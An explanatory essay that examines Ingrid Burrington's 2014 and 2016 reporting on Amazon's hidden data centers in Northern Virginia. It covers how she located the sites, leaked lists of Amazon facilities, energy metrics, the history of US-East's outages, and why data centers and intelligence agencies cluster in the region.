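# Ingrid Burrington's reporting on Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia

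## How Burrington came to write about data centers, 2013 to 2015

Ingrid Burrington is an artist and writer in Brooklyn, New York, whose work covers the internet's cables and buildings and the companies and governments behind them. In January 2016 The Atlantic published Burrington's essay on Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia, the suburbs of Washington where many US intelligence agencies and defense contractors have offices. Defense One also ran the full text, as *Why Amazon's Data Centers Are Hidden in US Spy Country* (2016). The essay was the last in a series from a road trip across the United States, and it returned to a region Burrington had first written about in 2014, in *The cloud is not the territory* for Waging Nonviolence.

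Burrington went to art school and has a degree in printmaking. She completed a doctorate in geography at the University of Delaware in January 2026. In Burrington and Whitney's *Looking In from the Outside* (2026), an interview for the Social Science Research Council, she dates her work about computers to about 2013. That year Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents on the agency's mass collection of communications. In Inverse's *Want to See the Physical Internet?*, Burrington recalls that she didn't know what the internet looked like, but doubted that it looked like the abstract imagery television news used to illustrate the story. One result was *Networks of New York* (2016), an illustrated field guide to the manhole covers, road markings and cables of the city's internet, which the reviewer Joe Shaw welcomed as an accessible introduction to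 research on the subject.

Burrington still dislikes being called a "real" journalist, but the title was useful in 2015, when a request from The Atlantic got her inside a Facebook data center. Facebook would not have replied to an unknown artist.

### The buildings and the network

In those years Burrington had to start by explaining what a data center was. A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power, cooling and network connections they need. Companies such as Google build data centers for their exclusive use. Others house and connect the machines of many users. *At Cermak* (London Review of Books, 2014) describes one of these, in a former Chicago printworks that once produced Time, Life and the Sears catalogue. Renting space for one's own servers in someone else's data center is called colocation. The tenant gets power, cooling and nearby networks without waiting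 for construction, but depends on the landlord's building.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's business of renting out computing and storage over the internet. Customers usually choose a region, which is a geographic cluster of data centers, and one or more availability zones within it, rather than a particular building. Each region has at least two zones, and each zone has one or more data centers. AWS keeps the zones apart so that customers who use more than one can keep running if a fire or power failure hits one of them. The oldest region is in Northern Virginia, and Burrington calls it US-East in her January 2016 essay.

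The internet's backbone is the set of high-capacity fiber lines and routers that carry data between networks. An internet exchange is a place where separate networks connect and exchange traffic; MAE-East, one of the first, opened in the Washington area in 1992. When someone in Boston opens a web page hosted on an AWS server in Virginia, the request leaves their internet provider's network, crosses into Amazon's at an exchange or over a private link, and travels along long-distance fiber to the data center. The page comes back by a similar route.

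Burrington wrote in the Waging Nonviolence essay that a site near the backbone and an exchange gains milliseconds over its competitors. That is true if the competitors are several hundred miles away. But light travels roughly 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so moving a server from one Northern Virginia suburb to the next changes the round trip by only a fraction of a millisecond. For most tenants, the number of networks they can reach cheaply probably matters more.

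### The 2014 essay

*The cloud is not the territory* begins with the word "cloud". When people say that Facebook or the NSA keeps their data "in the cloud", they mean on a server connected to other servers. Burrington accepts this as technically accurate, but she objects to the image it evokes, of data drifting off like a thought bubble to nowhere in particular. Tung-Hui Hu, a former network engineer, is also concerned with the mismatch between this airy image and the hard drives and cooling units it depends on. The Los Angeles Review of Books reviews Hu's book on the subject, *A Prehistory of the Cloud*, in *Cloudy With a Chance of Dystopia*.

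Burrington argues that users tolerate companies knowing so much about them partly because they mistakenly think the internet takes up no space, and so do not think of their data as being held by someone else in a physical building. In her view, once data is held by firms that comply with national security orders and sell data to third parties, it is "effectively no longer ours".

This is the weakest step in the essay. Burrington offers no survey or interviews about what users believe, and many people know that Google holds their mail but use the service anyway because it is free and good. The argument also relies too much on where data is stored. A court order can reach a server in someone's own basement, and encryption can stop the owner of a distant server from reading what is on it. It would be more defensible to claim only that people who don't know who holds their data, or where, are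 badly placed to object to what happens to it.

Burrington also calls the secrecy around data centers a choice. Her evidence is the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library that keeps its servers in a space open to the public. This is weak evidence on its own because public access is the Archive's whole purpose, while the operators who cite security have defense contractors among their tenants. Facebook's later decision to let a reporter in is stronger evidence, because Facebook has plenty to protect.

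Burrington writes that surveillance also depends on "normal, non-spooky humans": engineers at colocation centers that defense contractors use, county officials who want a bigger tax base, real-estate companies entering a new market, and energy companies glad to have such a large customer. One of the landlords, Corporate Office Properties Trust, was half the reason for her trip. None of these people directs mass surveillance or is directly responsible for it, but it could not run without them, and some of their decisions are made at meetings residents can attend, such as county zoning hearings. This emphasis set Burrington apart from a lot of art about surveillance at the time. In the interview with Whitney, she recalls a very serious "encrypt all your stuff" style that fetishized surveillance and left people feeling powerless.

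The problem is that this spreads responsibility over so many people that each bears very little. The engineer who keeps a colocation center cool is also keeping hospital records and cartoons online. If that work sustains surveillance, so does delivering diesel for the generators. Burrington partly concedes this, writing that none of this infrastructure has to serve surveillance by design, and she turns from blame to policy. She suggests that government money for cloud services could favor uses other than intelligence and policing. Her example is NASA, which used AWS to make climate data public. Regulators could make companies treat privacy as a user's right. The internet's infrastructure could be treated like highways, water management or food safety, as something the public has a right to understand and its owners have a duty to explain.

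That last proposal is about disclosure and does not require public ownership. Food safety is the closest of the three comparisons, because private firms do the work and public inspectors check it. Burrington does not specify what data-center owners would have to reveal, which matters because a list of a building's tenants might be of some help to an attacker, while its yearly electricity and water use would be of little. Her later writing also makes the category of infrastructure harder to apply. In *The Infrastructural Power Beneath the Internet as We Know It* (2021), she observes that practically every layer of modern technology is infrastructure to some degree. If so, a legislator cannot tell from the word alone which layers to treat like roads.

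Burrington herself raises the best objection to visiting data centers to understand mass surveillance. In the second paragraph, she writes that it is "like studying rook design to understand chess". A rook's shape doesn't show how the piece moves or who is winning. Similarly, a visitor to a data center can see fences and generators, but not whose data is inside or who may read it. At DC-6, a colocation data center in Manassas, Burrington interpreted the isolation and black gates as a display of security for prospective tenants, but admitted that she could never confirm whether the security extended to the server racks.

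Her defense is that data centers are built where they are for specific reasons, among them natural resources, local politics, economics and the history of the internet. Those reasons leave records that an outsider can find, and Burrington uses some of them in the essay to write about Loudoun County, where much of the region's building was going on. The records can explain a data center's location but reveal very little about surveillance, and Burrington acknowledges how hard it is to connect the properties to the news stories. Throughout her day in Virginia, her phone sent her location to a Google server. The day ended outside a building that was probably Amazon's, where a guard asked her to stop taking photographs.

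### The road trip for The Atlantic

In her Atlantic series of late 2015, Burrington pursued the same question across the country, beginning in an old laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In January 2016, members of an internet-history mailing list argued over the Virginia essay. Andrew Blum (2016), in *Ingrid Burrington on North Virginia*, reminded them that it was one part of a series and recommended the pieces on Utah and on a submarine cable at Point Arena, California.

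Of Burrington's Atlantic articles, only the January 2016 essay is evidently about Virginia. The summary lines of the others, reproduced on dotat.at, refer to Iowa, California, Utah, Facebook's data centers, and sites overseas. One line, about an AT&T relic and the Cold War, names no place, so that essay may also be about Virginia. *Finding Dark Fiber in a Desert Ghost Town* (2015) is set in the American West. Burrington's known reporting on Northern Virginia therefore consists of two essays, written about two years apart. The earlier one contains most of the detail on taxes and land.

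In Nextgov's *Why Is NSA's Largest Data Center in the Middle of a Desert?* (2015), Burrington applies her "non-spooky humans" argument to a single building, asking why the agency built in Bluffdale, a small city in a state short of water. Part of the answer is Utah's technology industry, which grew from the University of Utah's role as one of the first four nodes of ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet. The city government also played a part. In 2011 Bluffdale gave the NSA a generous water rate, and officials hoped that a new water line would bring in other development. Contractors do not seem to have followed, and by 2014 the city faced national criticism over reports that the data center used 1.7 million gallons a day during a drought. Burrington has no document giving the NSA's own reasons, so the essay explains what made Utah a plausible choice but leaves open why the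 agency chose it.

The essay on railroads explains its mechanism more clearly. "Networks tend to follow networks", Burrington writes in the opening, which thelakelander reposted on a Florida forum as *How Railroad History Shaped Internet History* (2015). The essay is set in Council Bluffs, Iowa, where the Union Pacific's part of the first transcontinental railroad began and where Google later built a data center. A long extract in Legally Sociable's *Parallel railroad and Internet networks* explains the economics. A company that wants to lay cable from Denver to Salt Lake City can negotiate with every landowner on the way, or make a deal with one railroad that already controls a continuous strip of land. Telegraph companies realized this first. The railroads liked the arrangement because it brought in rent and gave them lines for their own operations. The telephone company Sprint grew out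 of the Southern Pacific's internal communications network.

An accident in July 2001 showed that the rail and fiber networks physically overlap. A freight train derailed in a tunnel under Baltimore and burned for days, and the fire melted a pipe of fiber-optic lines that ran along the railroad's right-of-way. Varnelis recounts in *Centripetal City* that this disrupted traffic between New York and Miami, and that the Hearst Corporation in New York lost its email. As recently as February 2026, a company named Midwest FiberPath announced plans for a 1,200-mile fiber line centered on Iowa that would use railroad rights-of-way, according to BriefGlance's *Iowa Becomes AI Hub with New 1,200-Mile Fiber Backbone* (2026).

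Railroads alone don't explain Iowa's data centers, since they also run through thousands of American towns that have none. Burrington says in the essay that many forces shaped Iowa's industry, and the summary line of the follow-up, *Why Are There So Many Data Centers in Iowa?* (2015), lists "Networks, land, power, and taxes." Google's *Iowa* reports that the company has put more than $20 billion into the state since 2007. Old rights-of-way help explain where the fiber went, but explaining that investment also requires considering land, power, and taxes.

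### Measuring the electricity

Power is the subject of Nextgov's *The Environmental Toll of a Netflix Binge* (2015), another of the Atlantic essays. Burrington begins with the industry's favorite measure, power-usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a ratio:

PUE = total power the data center uses ÷ power its computing equipment uses

A data center whose servers draw 10 megawatts and whose cooling, lighting and other systems draw 2 has a PUE of 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. A perfect score is 1.0. The ratio shows how much power goes to things other than computing, but not how much the building uses in total or whether that power comes from coal or wind. A site ten times as large can have the same score. PUE can even get worse when a company uses less power. If more efficient servers cut the computing load from 10 megawatts to 8 and the other systems still draw 2, total use falls but PUE rises to 1.25. Nathan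 Ensmenger, a historian of computing at Indiana University, told Burrington that PUE was an "atrocious metric" that ignored everything interesting.

Burrington then tried to work out an absolute figure and slipped. Google had said that its data centers accounted for 0.01 percent of the world's electricity use. World consumption in 2012 was 19,710 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). From these numbers Burrington concluded that Google used about as much electricity in a year as Turkey. The correct sum is:

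0.0001 × 19,710 billion kWh ≈ 2 billion kWh a year

Turkey used roughly a hundred times that. The likeliest explanation is a lost percent sign, because multiplying by 0.01 instead of 0.0001 gives 197 billion kWh, which is about Turkey's consumption at the time. Burrington suspected a problem. The essay says that the number "seems impossibly high" and sets beside it Google's 2011 disclosure that it used 260 million watts, or 260 megawatts. Running the check to the end would have exposed the mistake:

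260 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.3 billion kWh a year

The two Google figures agree, and the comparison with Turkey is wrong by a factor of about 100. The essay's figure for Facebook, 986 million kWh, is also consistent with them, since it puts Google's use at a little over twice Facebook's, whereas the Turkey comparison would put it at 200 times. The error does not affect the criticism of PUE, but it exaggerates Google's electricity use, which in those years was about that of one mid-sized American city.

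Gary Cook of Greenpeace told Burrington that when Greenpeace pointed out that Facebook's data centers ran on 50 to 60 percent coal, the company first replied by talking about efficiency, which is a separate issue from where the power comes from. In 2011 Facebook committed to running entirely on renewable energy. Burrington gives Greenpeace much of the credit but adds that there was also a commercial motive, because renewable power has a steadier price than coal and makes long-term budgeting easier.

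Large customers could also influence the utilities. Google pressed Duke Energy into creating a renewable-energy program in North Carolina. Smaller colocation companies had much less influence, and Switch, a data-center company in Las Vegas, got renewable power from its utility only after Apple had demanded it.

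## The January 2016 essay and Amazon's secrecy

Burrington made Northern Virginia her last stop because a fault there can take Netflix, Instagram and GitHub offline across much of the United States. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered no tours, and its website gave only rough locations for its data centers. AWS declined to comment when she asked how it had ended up in the region and how it chose between leasing old buildings and constructing new ones. She expected to find only parts of US-East.

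### Looking for Vadata

Amazon runs its data centers through a subsidiary, Vadata, Inc. A company can keep its brand off a building but still has to deal with the local government and utilities, and Amazon's paperwork with them used the name Vadata. Burrington searched for that name on Google, and some searches returned map entries, which she thought Google's software had probably picked up from obscure municipal documents. She also found addresses, fines from utility companies and records of tax arrangements for AWS in the documents themselves. According to the text in Defense One, her search produced a handful of Vadata addresses in Ashburn, Sterling, Haymarket, Manassas and Chantilly. For finding other companies' data centers, she recommended Foursquare, an app on which people announced where they were.

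An address found this way shows that Vadata had business there at some point, but not that Amazon occupies the whole building or is still there.

Burrington already knew the Sterling building from the trip behind her 2014 essay. Shortly before that trip, a friend had sent her coordinates and an outline of how he found them. He had started with a program called traceroute. Every internet packet carries a counter, and each router that handles the packet lowers the counter by one. The router that brings it to zero discards the packet and normally sends back an error message with its own numerical address. Traceroute collects the addresses of the routers along the way to a website by sending packets with the counter set to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The friend then looked up the locations of those addresses.

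That last step is imprecise. Location databases often identify only the town, and some list a company's office instead of the location of its equipment. Traceroute could have pointed the friend toward Sterling, but it could hardly have identified a particular warehouse. The second clue, a stray Google Maps label that read "Amazon-Vadata", was much more specific.

The Ashburn site was the easiest to find because Data Center Knowledge printed its street address after a fire broke out on the roof on January 9, 2015. The building was still under construction, and Amazon told reporters that it would become an AWS data center, according to CNN's *Amazon data center on fire in Virginia* (2015).

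### What stood there

The Sterling building was next door to a pet resort and down the road from a strip mall. It had water tanks, generators, high fences and cameras. Burrington wrote in Waging Nonviolence that the only logos she saw on her first visit were Caterpillar's, on the generators, and a security firm's, on the guard's badge. She had expected the building to be one of the more intimidating places on her list, but it was the smallest.

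In Ashburn, the new data center faced Ashby Ponds, a retirement community. The data center had high black gates and landscaping that partly hid the building, much like the defense contractors' office parks nearby. Burrington suspected that COPT, the landlord she had been following since 2014, was involved in the project. A third data center, in a town she doesn't name, stood beside what looked like a disused freight line, near a brick wholesaler, a gutter supplier and a state depot that maintained road vehicles.

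Of the three sites, Amazon had confirmed only the one in Ashburn. The caption in the 2014 essay calls the Sterling building "probably" Amazon's, and the 2016 essay drops the qualifier, with the Vadata search as its only new evidence. That search is the only evidence that the building by the railway is Amazon's.

### The leaked lists

In October 2018 WikiLeaks released an internal Amazon list of more than 100 data centers in nine countries. WikiLeaks' *Amazon Atlas* (2018) dates the document to late 2015, so it describes roughly the network that Burrington went looking for. The list names Vadata as one of the subsidiaries Amazon used. At one rented site, Amazon used the name "Vandalay Industries" on badges and in letters to the building manager, apparently a joke about the fake employer in the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

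The list includes the Ashburn address from the fire reports and a data center on Squire Court in Sterling. Checkbook's *Olde Towne Pet Resort* puts a pet resort on the same street, but Burrington never named the resort, so this is only a probable match. Nobody can check the building by the railway, because the essay gives neither its street nor its town.

Amazon did not authenticate the list. ITPro Today's *WikiLeaks Publishes What It Says Is a List of Amazon Data Centers* called its accuracy unclear at the time, and AWS declined to comment to DCD, a trade publication. The Ashburn match is weak evidence that the list is genuine, since a forger could have taken that address from the news. The Sterling match is slightly better evidence, because Burrington had published a description but no address. If the list is right, Amazon had 38 buildings in Northern Virginia, and Burrington reported on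 only a handful of them.

A larger leak followed in 2025. According to SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* (2025), Amazon used 924 data centers in more than 50 countries in 2023, when industry estimates ranged from 100 to 475. An online directory listed four data centers in Germany, while the leaked records listed 50.

"Twice as many as previously reported" is accurate, but it makes the hidden part sound bigger than it is. Bloomberg saw the same documents, and its story in Transport Topics, *Amazon Data Center Count Surges Past 900 Sites*, counts more than 440 colocation sites, some of them just a few racks in a rented room. Together they supplied about a fifth of Amazon's computing power. Without them the total is about 480, close to the 449 that one commercial tracker had counted. Amazon had also nearly disclosed the total itself. In late 2023 the head of AWS said that it had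 three times as many data centers as its nearest competitor, and Microsoft was then advertising 300.

The leak also adds less to what was known about Virginia than about sites abroad, because Amazon concentrates the data centers it owns outright in Virginia and Ohio. A month earlier, Riddle and O'Brien (2025), in *‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’*, had already reported a Gartner analyst's statement that Amazon had "well over 100" data centers in Virginia.

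Amazon's spokeswomen did not dispute the count in their replies to the two outlets. One told Bloomberg that Amazon owns and operates most of its data centers and uses other companies' space when it needs extra capacity or reach. The other told SourceMaterial that Amazon leads data-center operators in efficiency and has been the largest corporate buyer of renewable energy for five years in a row.

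### Amazon's reasons

Amazon's main reason for hiding the buildings is security. In 2012 Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, said that the company left data-center addresses off its own intranet and deliberately made the buildings nondescript. The Register's *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012) reports that Schmidt had to ask a vice-president before visiting one. Customers could not visit at all, and Schmidt thought they would learn nothing useful if they did. In a security FAQ, AWS still calls the locations "strictly confidential" and tells customers to rely on its audit reports instead. According to Bloomberg's story, Amazon also wants to keep operational details from competitors.

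The danger is real. In 2021 a Texas man, Seth Pendley, was sentenced to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. He believed that its servers provided services to the FBI and the CIA and hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. When Pendley pleaded guilty, the Justice Department said the target was on Smith Switch Road, which is also the road of Burrington's Ashburn site. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS on the structural damage, lost power and water damage from putting out the fires.

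But Pendley had already chosen a building and drawn a map of it. An informant and an undercover FBI employee, not the secrecy, stopped the plot. Hiding addresses may deter a casual attacker, but it probably does little against one willing to spend an afternoon searching, which is about what Burrington's method required.

A commentator at DCD suspected that Amazon's secrecy about locations was also marketing, because a cloud with no address seems less like a set of buildings. AWS's new regions in Canada and Britain appealed to customers partly because they could keep their data in those countries, but Amazon would not say where the buildings were. No document supports the suspicion about marketing, but SourceMaterial's *Amazon strategised about keeping water use secret* describes a leaked strategy paper about water from October 2022, a month before AWS began a campaign to present itself as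 "water positive". An Amazon spokeswoman called the paper obsolete and said that a document's existence doesn't guarantee that it is accurate or final. If the paper reflects what Amazon did, the company was also secretive to protect its reputation, at least about its use of resources.

### Logistics and the power grid

The brick wholesaler and the freight line suggested to Burrington that Amazon has always been more a logistics company than a shop. A startup used to have to buy servers, find somewhere to put them and guess how many it would need. With AWS, it can rent what it needs, pay for what it uses and order more if it grows. Burrington credits this with much of that decade's technology boom, and names Airbnb and Slack as customers. Customers stop thinking about the buildings and no longer see what happens in and around them. She writes that the hidden part might be warehouse working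 conditions in Amazon's shopping business, and energy in AWS.

Burrington's point about labor is weak. She reports nothing about the people who work in data centers, and buyers of nearly anything, including a loaf of bread, don't see the work behind it. Her point about energy is stronger, because Amazon was withholding figures that an outsider would need. Greenpeace had called AWS the least transparent of the big technology companies on energy and carbon.

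Her best example is a comparison that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made in Brad Stone's book *The Everything Store*. Bezos said that a century ago, a factory that wanted electricity had to build its own small power plant. Once the grid arrived, factories scrapped their generators and bought power from it, and he said computing was now changing in the same way. Burrington objects that data centers need so much electricity that Amazon has to build new substations for them.

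Bezos compared AWS to an electric utility to explain why customers would stop owning servers, and he was right about that. AWS can resemble a utility even though it needs electricity, since water companies also need plenty of it for their pumps. But his comparison leaves out the physical resources the service uses. Burrington doesn't mention that the comparison also works against Amazon. Electric utilities in the United States answer to regulators and report how much power they sell, so if AWS is the new grid, it is odd that Amazon has never published how much energy its data centers use.

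Amazon has become somewhat more open since 2016. AWS now offers a digital tour of a data center, and AWS's *Virginia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) has a section for PUE and for the liters of water used per kilowatt-hour. Both measures are ratios, so neither gives a total. The 2025 leak allows a rough one. Amazon's colocation sites used 7.8 million megawatt-hours in 2023 and held about a fifth of its computing power. If the rest used electricity at the same rate, then:

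7.8 million ÷ 0.2 = 39 million megawatt-hours a year

The true figure is probably lower because colocation sites tend to be less efficient, the computing researcher Shaolei Ren told Sushmita (2025) in *‘Dirty Energy Empire’*. Burrington complained in 2016 that it was easier to find an Amazon data center than to learn how much energy AWS used. A decade later, outsiders still need leaked documents to make even a rough estimate.

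### Storage and history

Burrington ends the essay with a different worry, that people have confused the cloud's seemingly endless storage with history. "Databases alone are not archives", she writes, "any more than data centers are libraries." She doesn't explain the difference, but the usual distinction is that archivists decide what to keep, describe it so that strangers can find it, and stay responsible for it, while a database stores whatever its owner puts there for as long as someone pays and the machines keep working.

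After the drone strikes, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati availability zones or only in Bahrain, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The damage in Bahrain affected several zones, more than the services were designed to withstand.

To show how much of the internet ran on AWS, Burrington's essay cited a 2012 blog post by DeepField, a network-analysis startup, but the post had already disappeared. She wrote that DeepField found a third of all daily internet usage touched a site on AWS. News reports from 2012 describe the finding more carefully. DeepField had analyzed several weeks of anonymous traffic from mainly North American internet providers. MacSurfer's *Amazon's Secretive Cloud Carries 1 Percent of the Internet* reports that a third of the several million users in the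 data visited at least one site that used Amazon's infrastructure each day.

Amazon's share of internet traffic was far smaller, about 1 percent, according to *Amazon cloud mopping up 1% of internet traffic*. YouTube had accounted for 6 percent in 2010. A user who spent all day on other companies' servers and opened one page on Amazon's would still count toward the estimated third of users. Readers of Burrington's essay could easily miss this difference between users and traffic. NextDraft's *Your Cloud Atlas*, a newsletter item recommending the essay, misstated the estimate as a third of all internet traffic.

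Even the word "visited" may be too strong. The reporter Patrick Thibodeau noted that almost 21 percent of daily consumer connections to Amazon's cloud went to Truste, a company whose privacy seal appeared on many commercial sites. Many of those people had presumably opened a shop's page, which had fetched the seal from Amazon. The estimate is much too old to describe AWS now, but the Truste figure shows how a website can depend on Amazon for one small part without its visitors knowing.

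### Old equipment in old buildings

Burrington calls US-East the most fragile part of AWS because "it's old, and it's running on old equipment in old buildings." She then qualifies the claim, adding that this is what one might conclude from a day of driving around. That isn't a safe conclusion, because one of the buildings she saw was unfinished and an old warehouse can hold new servers.

The region does have a bad record. AWS publishes summaries of its most serious failures, and 11 of the 18 from 2011 to 2025 name US-East. Tobias Schmidt (2026), in *A Year of AWS Outages*, cites figures from StatusGator, which monitors status pages. It recorded ten outages and almost 34 hours of downtime in US-East in 2025, against about 12 hours in the next-worst region. Some of the gap is due to size, since US-East has more that can break and more customers to notice.

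The worst of those outages began late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to software. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back numerical addresses. One AWS program regularly drew up plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of another independently applied those plans.

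That night one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a second copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The second copy then deleted outdated plans, including the old one that was now live. This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty, and the automation could not repair it.

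Engineers restored the entry in about two and a half hours, but most of the outage came afterward. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB and had lost track of many of them. When it tried to re-register them all at once, the attempts timed out faster than it could complete them, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, which makes worn-out equipment an unlikely cause. The September 2015 outage, the last big one before Burrington's essay, had also started in DynamoDB and spread to other services, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*.

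A failure on May 7, 2026 fits her explanation better. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that part of a data center overheated and lost power, and that AWS had to bring in more cooling. This was a physical fault, but new cooling systems fail too, and as of July AWS had not added the event to its list of summaries. The failure was also more contained than the 2025 outage. AWS said that it affected only one availability zone, according to Quartz (2026). Matt Wood, an AWS manager, had once assured viewers in CBS News' *The heart of "The Cloud" is in Virginia* that they wouldn't notice if someone blew up one of the company's data centers, but this failure kept the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase from processing trades for close to seven hours.

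Age probably also matters because US-East was the first region and many customers never left it. Schmidt notes that AWS still introduces new features there first. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, told Riddle and O'Brien that many customers use it wherever in the world they are. Some of Amazon's own software also uses US-East wherever it runs. For about an hour and a half in October 2025, customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analyzing data, could not run queries in any region with one common type of login, because Redshift was checking those logins in Northern Virginia.

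## Why data centers and intelligence agencies share the region

Burrington knew Northern Virginia as "spook country" before she knew it as a center of the internet. On her drive for the 2016 essay, she missed an exit in McLean and turned around at the entrance to a bland office park with surprisingly heavy security, which she later learned was the headquarters of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In the text that Defense One ran, she attributes the overlap between data centers and intelligence agencies to "a confluence of histories" rather than a conspiracy, although the essay's headline, which describes the data centers as "hidden" in spy country, suggests that Amazon came because the spies were there.

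Burrington draws on *Internet Alley* for those histories. The 2008 book by Paul Ceruzzi, a historian at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, is about Tysons Corner, a suburban crossroads about ten miles west of the White House. In Burrington's account, the Cold War gave the government reasons to spread out from Washington, and highways made Tysons Corner easy to reach. Defense contractors filled its office parks. Network companies joined them and linked their networks there, and those connections attracted data centers.

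### Roads and contractors

People spread over suburbs were more likely to survive a nuclear attack than people packed into a city, and the highways that served the suburbs could also carry troops. Burrington argues that both considerations influenced the development of Tysons Corner, which was far enough from Washington to be fairly safe and close enough to reach. The Metropole's *The Capital's Surveillance Shadow* (2019) cites the historian Margaret O'Mara on President Truman's policy of "industrial dispersion", which the government pursued quietly because it feared a nuclear strike on crowded cities.

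But dispersal is only part of the explanation. Franklin Roosevelt helped choose the Pentagon's site in 1941, before anyone had an atomic bomb, and the government built a network of highways around it at the same time. After the war, the military came to depend on outside researchers to analyze weapons and tactics. RAND, the best known of their organizations, was in California. The armed services set up similar organizations around Washington because they "wanted scientists nearby", as Ceruzzi puts it in a line The Metropole quotes. Dispersal, by contrast, was a reason to locate far from the capital. Ten miles was also poor protection against hydrogen bombs, which both superpowers had tested by the end of 1955.

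Burrington's example of an early military outpost is a microwave tower at Tysons Corner, which she dates to 1952 and describes as the first of several relays between Washington and a ring of secret bunkers. The publisher's description of Ceruzzi's book, reposted in *Paul E. Ceruzzi* (dusan, 2010), mentions a government-owned radio tower there with a sign warning visitors not to photograph or sketch it. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Tyson’s Corner Communications Tower, Virginia* calls it an old AT&T tower that once linked to the Pentagon. Neither description confirms the date or the bunkers. The tower is very unlikely to have attracted data centers, since microwave relays send signals through the air and internet companies needed fiber in the ground. It is evidence only that the government was using the crossroads before the big roads were built.

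Those roads were the Dulles Access Road of 1962, which leads to the airport, and the Capital Beltway of 1964. In the slides for a talk about his book *Internet Alley*, Ceruzzi (2009) attributes Tysons Corner to their "chance alignment". Burrington also writes about the alignment, but she does so right after the passage on nuclear attack, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly by Ceruzzi's account, that military planners had intended the result.

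The contractors' arrival is the best-supported part of the explanation. According to Ceruzzi's slides, two nonprofit research organizations, MITRE and the Research Analysis Corporation, were at Tysons Corner. By about 1965, people in Washington felt that such nonprofits weren't working, and for-profit firms were taking up the business. Most of these firms, including BDM and SAIC, also settled in or around Tysons Corner.

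Developers had a large part in this. Gerald Halpin's company promised every scientist a window and hid the parking behind banks of earth, much like the landscaping around Amazon's site in Ashburn. Another developer, John "Til" Hazel, built so much of Northern Virginia that the journalist Joel Garreau thought only Pierre L'Enfant, who designed the capital, had done more to shape the Washington area. In 2014 Burrington counted real-estate companies among the "non-spooky humans" behind surveillance, so it is odd that she left them out of the history two years later.

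### MAE-East and the move to Ashburn

The office parks later housed network companies such as MCI, AOL and UUNET, an early commercial internet provider. Burrington writes that this concentration of companies, together with "a whole lot of support" from the National Science Foundation, made Tysons Corner the home of MAE-East.

The NSF became involved later than this implies, as John Curran, the head of the registry that assigns internet addresses in North America, pointed out on the internet-history mailing list on January 11, 2016. MAE-East was already running by then. UUNET, PSI and Sprint had set it up in 1992 at the Tysons Corner site of Metropolitan Fiber Systems. The NSF then used MAE-East as the model for its four Network Access Points, which were official places for networks to meet, and named it as one of them.

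Curran called this a minor detail, but it matters for an essay about the government's influence on the internet. Private companies built the exchange, and a federal agency copied and endorsed it. The endorsement probably still helped, because it gave other networks a reason to choose MAE-East over a rival. It may not have come with money, since Curran describes the NSF's plan as "zero-dollar", but the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state's business-promotion agency, says MAE-East received a grant.

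The same question came up on the list five years later, in *Why was MAE East located in Northern Virginia?* Goldman (2021) had always assumed that the government had influenced the choice or that an unfamiliar railway line ran through the area. Woodcock (2021), who runs Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that supports internet exchanges, replied that MAE-East predated the NSF program by about a year and that the internet providers themselves had decided to connect there.

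Goldman's guess about a railway was a good one, though. According to the Lexington Institute, a think tank that summarized Ceruzzi's book, companies buried fiber under the right-of-way of the defunct Washington & Old Dominion Railroad. Burrington had described the same practice in her essay on railroads and the internet in Iowa, but she doesn't mention this railroad in the Virginia essay.

Once an exchange exists, it attracts more networks. Without one, every pair of networks that wants to trade traffic directly needs its own link:

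number of links = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Connecting every pair of networks directly takes 10 links for five networks and 1,225 for 50. At an exchange, each network can instead run one line to a shared switch and reach all the others that agree to exchange traffic with it. The fiftieth network to join can reach up to 49 others through that one line, while at an empty site it would reach none. A data center next door can offer its tenants the same choice of networks cheaply.

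TaoSecurity's *A Brief History of the Internet in Northern Virginia* (2015) explains the whole cluster by this mechanism. Bloomberg Businessweek had written that data centers were in Virginia because "the Beltway has massive data needs". TaoSecurity replied that they were there because of the networks, not Washington's demand. The history appeared a month before Burrington's essay and supports the later part of her argument.

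Burrington's accounts differ on where MAE-East was. In 2014, in Waging Nonviolence, she put it in Loudoun County, and in 2016 she put it in Tysons Corner, which is in Fairfax County. The later account is more accurate for 1992. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *8100 Boone Blvd. Data Center, Virginia* identifies the original building as an office block at Tysons Corner. But MAE-East had several sites. The state agency says it began in Washington and soon spread to both counties, and a later list of sites in RIPE's *MAE® ATM Service* includes one in Ashburn, in Loudoun.

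Most of the region's data centers are now around Ashburn, about 15 miles west of Tysons Corner, and Burrington doesn't explain the move. After an AWS outage, Ceruzzi wrote to fellow historians of computing that Tysons Corner had been the center of data switching and storage when he was writing the book, but that it had since shifted to Ashburn, an old farming community. He had found the address of Amazon's building there, and he recommended seeing the data centers by bicycle from the trail that now follows the old railroad.

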